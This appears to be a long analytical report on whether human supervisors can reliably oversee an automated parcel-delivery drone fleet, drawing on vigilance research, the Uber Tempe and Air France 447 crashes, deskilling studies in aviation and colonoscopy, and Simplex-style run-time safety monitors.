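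Another difficulty is automation complacency, which means checking a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any engine fault the system missed. They caught about a third of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it switched between high and low. They monitored the engine well when that was their only job, which suggests that complacency depends largely on how people divide their attention between tasks. Supervisors are therefore likely to miss more failures if their company gives them paperwork to fill the quiet hours, or five drones each instead of one.

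In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks include monitoring, which people do badly when little happens, and taking over in an emergency, which is harder than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that a computer may decide faster and use more data than any person can, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

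In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Such agents often stop to request permission, and users who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them closely, a problem the researchers call approval fatigue. Their position paper collects other people's findings and reports no new experiment, but it shows that adding a human supervisor doesn't solve the attention problem. Bainbridge also argued that operators lose the skill they would need in an emergency, which is a separate problem for the directors.

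### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with the company's own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives the probable cause as the operator failing to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. According to the NTSB's page about the crash, the road was dry and had street lighting.

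The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" and back, and couldn't predict where she was going. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. *Blind Spot*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, explains that each new classification reset the tracking, so the software didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

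Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Its engineers had also made the car wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres. The alert to the operator therefore sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is too little time for anyone to take over a car.

An operator who was watching the road wouldn't have needed the alert, which came far too late for anyone relying on it to stop the car. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour and was about 100 metres from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 50 metres. Such a driver could have noticed Herzberg as late as 2.8 seconds before the impact and still stopped in time.

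The operator was at fault, but the NTSB also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one less than five months earlier, while GM's Cruise used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. In this case, fixing the software might have helped more than any improvement in the operator's attention.

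### Planted faults

Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so an established practice is to have software insert pictures of fictional ones into the X-ray images of real bags. The software then tells screeners whether they caught each one. This makes threats appear more often, gives screeners practice and lets managers measure how many they miss.

The experiments on rare targets offer some support for this. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting volunteers to report more of the rare targets, and most failed. The method that worked was to give volunteers short practice periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. Volunteers then continued to report more of the targets for a while after targets became rare again.

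The company could copy this by replacing the live picture with a recording of a failing flight. If it did so on one flight in 100, each supervisor would see a planted fault about once a week. That may still be too rare, since Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of targets at the same one-in-100 rate. A ten-minute exercise at the start of each shift, with a failure in half the clips, would be closer to the method that worked. It would also avoid the risk of a real drone getting into trouble while its supervisor is watching a recording.

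However, supervisors who act on less evidence will also interrupt more sound flights. Suppose that the old controller's supervisors catch 60 of its 100 failures and take over on only 0.1 per cent of sound flights. If 5 per cent of takeovers end in a crash, the company has 48 crashes a year. If training with planted faults raises the two rates to 90 and 1 per cent, as assumed earlier, the total rises to 64, because supervisors take over on about 900 more sound flights. Training with planted faults suits supervisors with a landing button better than those with hand controls. The exercises should also include sound flights that look alarming, and give supervisors credit for leaving them alone.

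The directors would need planted faults to measure how often supervisors miss failures, even if the faults didn't improve anyone's attention. A supervisor who catches 30 planted faults out of 30 has a miss rate below about 10 per cent, by the formula used earlier for clean test records. This estimate holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones, so the clips should come from real failures, including those where glare washes out the picture, and the supervisor shouldn't be able to recognise them as planted.

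### Shorter shifts, alarms and better displays

Mackworth also tested rest breaks, and participants who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. European aviation-security rules normally require X-ray screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after at most 20 minutes of reviewing images. Short spells of watching are easy to arrange if supervisors have other work to rotate into, but they only prevent the decline over time. Failures remain just as rare, and the crash in Tempe happened after 19 minutes.

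An alarm can save more time than any change to the shifts, because the supervisor no longer has to find the fault unaided. But it works only for failures that some part of the machine can detect, and only if it sounds early enough. Designers also face the same trade-off as supervisors. With the old controller, if an alarm had the hit and false-alarm rates assumed earlier for supervisors, only about one in 12 alarms would signal a real failure, and supervisors would soon learn to expect nothing when it sounds. Uber's engineers avoided false alarms by making the system wait a second, which used up most of the time left to act.

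Better displays have the least direct evidence to support them. In the Tornado case, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was clear but wrong. The crew needed information that didn't come from the computer's classification, so the case supports the earlier argument for a second camera.

Recent studies of people who oversee AI systems focus more on what the work is like than on how many errors people catch. In workshops in 2025, Faas and colleagues gave small groups 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking selectively, such as by concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

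In a field study published in 2026, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then changed the interface. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors created a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted that the work mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if their corrections have no visible effect.

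A study of eight tutors can't prove much about drone supervisors, and it didn't measure whether the new interface helped the tutors find more errors. The tutors also reviewed conversations afterwards, without time pressure. But a drone supervisor gets even less feedback than they did, since weeks can pass without a flight on which supervision made a difference. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate their overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and build deliberate pauses into the software. Pauses suit an agent that is about to delete a file, but a drone in the air often can't wait.

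### When no training can help

The directors can now test each kind of failure on their list. For each one, they estimate the time between the first sign that a person could perceive and the crash, and subtract the signal delays and the drone's response. Real-time supervision of that failure is impossible, whatever the training, if either of these is true:

- The time left is shorter than about 0.2 seconds, the reaction time of an expert who is already concentrating.
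- Nothing the supervisor can see or hear distinguishes the failing flight from a sound one until it is too late.

Passing this test doesn't prove that supervision works. A supervisor with less than about 0.7 seconds, the fastest average time in the driving studies, would have to be ready to act at a level nobody keeps up through a working day. Between 0.7 and about five seconds, the result depends on the person, the alarm and the kind of override, and the company has to measure it with unannounced faults. Beyond about ten seconds, reaction speed hardly matters, and the outcome depends on the supervisor's attention and information.

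The supervisor cannot act in time to avoid the wall, because only 0.1 seconds are left. For a motor failure, the supervisor has 2.5 seconds. On the skewed curve used above, about half of the responses would be quick enough, assuming a loud alarm and a single button for the parachute. For the battery, the supervisor has almost three minutes, and a simple gauge can give the warning.

The drifting drone is the hardest case to judge because its supervisor has ample time, more than 38 seconds, but only if the screen shows the drift. If the map on the screen uses the same faulty position estimate as the controller, the drone will appear to be on course until it hits the building. A camera picture might reveal the drift to a supervisor who knows what the street should look like. Without a camera or another independent view, the directors should treat the drift like the wall, as a failure that nobody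 at the screen can prevent.

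## How supervisors lose skill and how they can keep it

Some failures leave a supervisor enough time to take over, but the supervisor can save the drone only if they can still fly. The directors' fifth question is whether people who watch 20 flights a day, nearly all uneventful, will keep that ability for a year or two, or lose it as Bainbridge predicted.

Supervisors who used to fly well can lose the skill, and those who start after the controller has taken over the flying may never learn it. Either group can also be poor at judging when to step in. Weak flying skills raise c, the share of takeovers that end in a crash, while poor judgement lowers the hit rate or raises the false-alarm rate.

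*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes three similar problems in medicine. Deskilling is losing an ability one already had. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because AI does the work through which people would have learned it. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from the machine's errors. For example, a supervisor who has only seen a controller land with a slight sideways drift may think the drift is normal.

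### What airline pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, calculating in their heads and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. The study tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. All 16 had learned to fly on basic instruments alone, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes.

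The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot on and 23 per cent with it off. When the researchers also took away the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, the figure was 15 per cent. These differences were not statistically significant.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer and its map, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio and reach the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the errors occurred because pilots failed to check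 the chart and work out what had to happen next.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the alerts that would have announced them. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many then followed the faulty instrument anyway. Five pilots never compared the bad altimeter with the good ones in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the others. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least four times. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

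Most of these pilots had already noticed what an alarm would have signaled, but they lacked the habit of working out which instrument to trust. A drone supervisor needs that habit when the map and the camera picture disagree.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their thinking skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish it. The experiment is also weaker evidence that the pilots had lost skills than that they lacked them, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation.

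The hand-flying results are probably too optimistic for the parcel company's drone supervisors, who may not touch the controls for months. Airline pilots still fly most take-offs and landings by hand, and 11 of these 16 sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, compared 57 airline pilots with very different amounts of practice and training on a 45-minute approach and landing. The amount of practice and training made a significant difference. Casner's group had only two pilots who practised without aids, so it could hardly have detected such an effect.

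### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence, while the captain rested.

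The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the airspeed reading on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds at the start.

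The warning system made matters worse. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the measurements of the wings' angle as invalid, which silenced the warning. When the copilot lowered the nose for a while, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to cause the alarm.

The BEA's findings on this accident fit never-skilling better than deskilling, though people often cite it as a case of deskilling. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year. But neither had any training in applying that procedure at high altitude or in hand-flying out of a stall there, so they had no such skills to forget. The BEA also blamed the shock of the event, poor coordination between the copilots and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed fault, so better training alone might not have saved the flight.

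Hours can be a poor measure of skill. In the 30 days before the accident, the two copilots had together logged 100 flying hours but only three landings. The company's supervisors will likewise build up thousands of hours of watching, which will be weak evidence of whether they can fly.

### Doctors who search with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

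Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before and in 145 of 648 after, a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

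The main objection is that other things changed at the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

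Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent on the inspection, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods, although one difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, and men have more adenomas.

In a journal letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill, paying less attention to spotting growths and more to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors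 call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

### Studies that found no loss

A longer study in Japan was more reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, they compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. The detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand got better even without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

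An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes these findings but notes that they come from a single hospital, that the research team included developers of the AI system, and that the study left out beginners. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide any loss of skill caused by the AI.

Henry and East (2026) raised a different concern in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors in the Japanese study had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the team thinks that doctors would hardly have needed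 AI to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way.

The letters put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.001. But the two groups were the same size, and if cancer were equally likely in both, 47 cases would split at least as unevenly as 31 to 16 about one time in 25. That is weak evidence of harm, from a study that wasn't designed to look for it. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancers. HMP Global Learning Network has since reported conference data in which 0.11 per cent of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21 per cent before it. Other things may have changed between the two periods.

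The most direct test so far is a Norwegian trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
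|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance between the periods before and after they had the AI. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to a rate of about 23 per cent, a drop of five points, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland.

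Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. The company's supervisors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they rely on the controller every day and have to work without it at short notice. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection rate did not fall.

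Very few studies cover beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

The colonoscopy studies don't settle whether AI deskills doctors, and the better-designed ones found no clear loss. The directors can take only limited comfort from this, because a doctor using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel wall in every patient. The closest equivalent in a drone would be a controller that highlights obstacles while a person flies.

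### Learning from a better player

A superhuman machine can also improve people's skill. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was. The moves improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than new moves had been before.

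A program graded the moves, so players who merely copied programs would also have scored higher. But copying good moves in the right positions is a form of learning, and the players had to find their moves without help during the game. They learned by studying with programs, which lets a professional choose a move, compare it with the program's and explore what would have happened next.

Bahnam and colleagues expect autonomous racing drones to help train human pilots in a similar way. A pilot could fly a turn, then see where MonoRace would have gone. Not everything will carry over, because people react more slowly and a path that suits the controller may be too risky for them. The company could still use the idea by having supervisors predict what the controller will do next, or fly a difficult landing in a simulator and compare it with the controller's. These exercises would give supervisors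 feedback they don't get from watching passively for eight hours a day.

### What aviation regulators recommend

The current guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular that airlines don't have to follow exactly. It starts from the principle that every pilot must be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, even for the whole flight. The FAA wants airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary passenger flights, at least periodically for an entire departure or arrival, and with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when conditions are suitable, considering the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is.

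The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of hand-flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that familiar test exercises may not measure real skill, because pilots know what is coming, and it recommends unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids. Accident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors in abnormal situations caused by poor thinking rather than poor handling, consistent with what Casner's group found in the simulator.

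US airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from stalls, both of which the Air France 447 crew needed to do. On long flights with extra crew, as on Air France 447, some pilots get little time at the controls, so the FAA wants airlines to give them regular hands-on flying.

Regulators haven't settled on how to prepare pilots for failures that no exercise covers. FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods* (2026) describes an approach that grades pilots on general abilities, such as problem solving and managing their workload, instead of on a fixed list of manoeuvres. The approach is widely accepted outside the United States, but the FAA wants to study it further because changing the present system might have unintended effects.

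### The crash rate at which supervisors stop helping

An airline can require that its pilots fly well by hand, but the parcel company needs a number. Takeovers help only while c stays below q, the chance that the flight would have crashed anyway. The table shows how far that limit falls as the machine improves, if supervisors still catch 90 per cent of failures:

| Controller fails | Limit on c if supervisors interrupt 1 sound flight in 100 | Limit on c if they interrupt 1 in 1,000 | Most crashes they could prevent in a year |
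|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1 |

Suppose that supervisors crash after 0.5 per cent of takeovers when fresh from flight training, and 2 per cent after a year of watching. Suppose also that they interrupt one sound flight in 100. With the old controller, which fails once in 1,000 flights, yearly crashes rise from about 15 to 32, still far fewer than the 100 without supervisors. With the improved controller, crashes rise from 6 to 21, compared with 10 without supervisors, so the supervisors now cause more crashes than they prevent.

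Suppose a day of simulator practice every week keeps the rate at 0.5 per cent. The company pays for 6,250 working days a year, 5,000 of watching and 1,250 of practice. At €200 a day, preventing a crash costs about €15,000 with the old controller and more than €300,000 with the improved one. The directors might accept the higher price only if a typical crash endangered people.

If the controller fails only once in 100,000 flights, even these well-trained supervisors would cause about five crashes a year and prevent one. To prevent more crashes than they cause, they would have to crash after fewer than 0.09 per cent of takeovers. The directors assumed earlier that human pilots crash on 0.05 per cent of ordinary parcel flights, so a takeover would have to be almost as safe as a routine flight, which no affordable training is likely to achieve.

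Better judgement is an easier way to stay under the limit. With the improved controller, rusty supervisors with the 2 per cent crash rate would bring the total down to about three crashes if they interrupted only one sound flight in 1,000. Greater restraint would probably make them miss more failures, but even if they caught only 60 per cent of them, the total would be about six, the same as for the well-trained supervisors who interrupt one flight in 100. These estimates slightly understate the restrained supervisors' crashes, because a larger share of their takeovers would involve drones that are hard to save.

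### Choosing the practice and checking the result

The company should therefore train supervisors in judgement at least as much as in handling. In one useful exercise, the supervisor starts in the middle of a simulated flight without being told whether anything is wrong. The supervisor has to compare the instruments with the camera picture, decide whether to intervene and, if necessary, fly the drone.

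Supervisors also need to practise taking over a sound drone and giving it back. With the improved controller and one needless takeover in every 100 sound flights, nearly all takeovers involve sound drones. If supervisors save half of the failing drones, they can crash at most 0.45 per cent of the sound ones they take over before they cause more crashes than they prevent. If they save nine in ten, the limit rises only to 0.81 per cent. A supervisor who quickly recognises a false alarm and returns control to the machine may prevent more crashes than one who can land a drone with a broken motor.

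Practising on real deliveries causes extra crashes, a problem that airlines face to a lesser degree. If supervisors flew one of their 20 daily flights by hand, they would fly 5,000 a year between them. At the human crash rate, two or three of those flights would crash each year, while the improved controller would crash one every two years. The two extra crashes a year would cancel half the benefit of having well-trained supervisors. Simulators and empty fields are better places to practise, although the company should check now and then that skill in the simulator carries over to a real drone.

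Nobody yet knows how many hours of practice are enough. The directors could find out by randomly assigning some supervisors to weekly sessions and others to monthly ones, then comparing their results in surprise tests. Newcomers need a full course of hand-flying before they start supervising. Casner and colleagues stress that their fairly reassuring results for handling apply to pilots who had already mastered it, so we can't expect refresher sessions to work for people who never learned the skill.

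Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. The test without the machine matters more to the company, because the combined record will look excellent as long as the controller rarely fails. If each supervisor works 220 days a year, the company employs about 23. Showing that their average crash rate is below 0.9 per cent takes about 335 simulator takeovers without a crash, or about 15 each. That is feasible for the group, but 15 takeovers without a crash rule out only a crash rate above 18 per cent for any one person. The company can therefore certify its supervisors as a team long before it can certify them individually.

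A supervisor is a backup pilot in name only if nobody has tested them without the machine, or if their result is worse than the limit and the company changes nothing. Other signs are easier to find. The training file may list hours of watching but no recent takeovers, or the same announced exercise every year, or it may show that nobody has ever failed the check. The directors can also ask what would happen if a supervisor failed tomorrow. If the supervisor would go back to the same screen with the same hand controls, the company isn't relying on that person's flying, and it would do better to disconnect the hand controls and leave only the landing button.

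## Forms of supervision that do not depend on human speed or skill

If the company disconnects the hand controls and keeps only the landing button, its supervisors no longer have to fly the drones, but they still have to spot trouble in time. The directors' sixth question is whether people can supervise the drones without quick reactions or piloting skill. The options differ mainly in whether the person acts before, during or after the flight.

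### Limits set before take-off

Before a flight, people can choose where the drone goes, which areas it may cross, how fast and how high it may fly, and what it must never do. Nobody has to hurry, so several people can check each limit and test it in a simulator.

A speed limit can give the supervisor much more time to react. When the company's drone missed a turn 30 metres from a wall, the supervisor had 0.1 seconds. At its cruising speed of 15 metres per second, the drone needs 22.5 metres to brake. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed it would need only 5.6 metres. It would also approach the wall more slowly, which would give the supervisor almost three seconds. The company could impose the lower speed only on streets with buildings close to the route.

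The military also uses supervision of this kind. Military Times reports that in 2026 the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a company founded by competitive drone racers. Neros says its winning design can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, so it can finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. The operator needs no piloting skill for that last stretch, but may be unable to call the drone back if a civilian walks up to the target.

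Limits fail when people set them wrongly or when the world changes afterwards. The Patriot computer that mistook a British Tornado for a missile was applying criteria that people had written in advance and that were too broad for Iraq. A drone's map may not show a crane that went up yesterday. Limits can also conflict. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If its software deals with the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary. The directors should therefore rank their limits so that, for example, a drone may enter a forbidden garden to avoid hitting a cyclist.

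### A monitor and a backup during the flight

During the flight, the simplest option is still the landing button. It is worth using when a crash would be sufficiently worse than a needless landing, as calculated earlier, and it works only if the machine can reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and hovering aircraft can come to rest, while an aeroplane must keep moving and may have to circle instead. A parcel drone can land, but not safely if it is above a motorway.

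Run-time assurance replaces the supervisor's reactions with software. An automatic monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted backup when the main controller nears a set limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe
- a simple safe controller
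- a monitor that applies a switching rule to choose between them

*Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of this kind of supervision. Its main flight controller is complex, and a simpler second one, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler design can handle.

The backup doesn't have to be good at the main controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A parcel drone's backup only has to brake, hover and land. Engineers can check a program that small far more thoroughly than a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat this check when the main controller changes. But they still want some confidence in the main controller, because the monitor is only an extra layer of protection.

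Most of the difficulty lies in setting the switching limit. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or program can save it. The monitor must therefore switch while the backup can still recover. For a drone flying straight at a wall, the rule is to switch when

distance to the wall ≤ v × t + v² / (2a) + margin

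Here v is the speed, t is the time the monitor needs to detect the problem and switch, and a is the rate at which the backup can slow the drone. The company's drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, if detection and switching take 0.1 seconds and the margin is 2 metres, the limit is 1.5 + 22.5 + 2 = 26 metres. A drone that misses its turn 30 metres from the wall reaches the limit after about a quarter of a second and stops 2 metres from the wall. The monitor is on board, so it loses no time to the radio link.

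Few situations are simple enough for such a formula. In others, the monitor can test each command before the drone carries it out. It calculates where the command would take the drone, then simulates the backup taking over from there. If the simulated backup reaches a safe state without breaking a limit, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup takes over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with these checks, even the backup can be an unverified neural network, because the system can fall back on the last backup plan that passed. One of its case studies proves that the method prevents collisions among F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally give unsafe commands.

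All of these guarantees depend on the numbers people put in. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared and the limit stays at 26 metres, the drone hits the wall at about 5 metres per second. If the engineers cautiously assume a rate of 3, the limit rises to 41 metres, and the drone will brake needlessly in many ordinary streets.

The monitor also needs to sense the danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems can share the same faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. If the company's monitor uses the same position estimate as the controller, it will miss the slow drift towards a building, which a separate distance sensor would catch. A supervisor who watched only the map would miss the drift too.

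Finally, the engineers must decide when the main controller gets control back. If that happens as soon as the drone stops, the controller may fly it at the same wall again. The backup could instead hold the drone in a hover until a person has looked at the picture and released the drone, a job that doesn't require speed.

### Reviewing flights and grounding the fleet

After the flights, people can read the logs, investigate incidents and change the limits or the software. The logs should record near misses and every switch to the backup. If the reviews reveal a serious enough problem, the directors can ground the fleet until engineers have found the cause.

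It helps to agree in advance on a trigger for grounding the fleet, because stopping the business will always look expensive on the day. If the directors ground the fleet whenever two drones crash in the same week, the improved controller, which fails on 10 of 100,000 flights a year, would cause a grounding by chance a little less than once a year. If a faulty software update raised the failure rate to one in 1,000, the fleet would have about a 57 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in any given week, and on average two or three drones would crash before the grounding.

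Under this form of supervision, somebody may get hurt before anyone learns of a problem. It also works badly for rare faults. The trigger would almost never catch a fault that causes one crash every 100,000 flights, or about one a year. The company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few drones first.

### The system that takes control from F-16 pilots

When a drone has both an automatic monitor and a supervisor with a button, the two can disagree, so the company has to decide beforehand which one takes priority. Official reports on crewed aircraft show that such disagreements can have very different outcomes.

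Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to pull out of the dive. The instructor had noticed the failure, understood it and chosen the right response, but could not move the student's controls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and rolled the aircraft upright into a climb when, according to Air Combat Command, the student had less than four seconds to live.

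Auto GCAS works like the monitor in a Simplex system, with the human pilot in place of the unproven controller. It continually calculates the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which appears to be older.

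Earlier systems only warned the pilot. A member of the laboratory's team told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force tried six of them on the F-16, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and others often ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what counted as interference, they had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.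 The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

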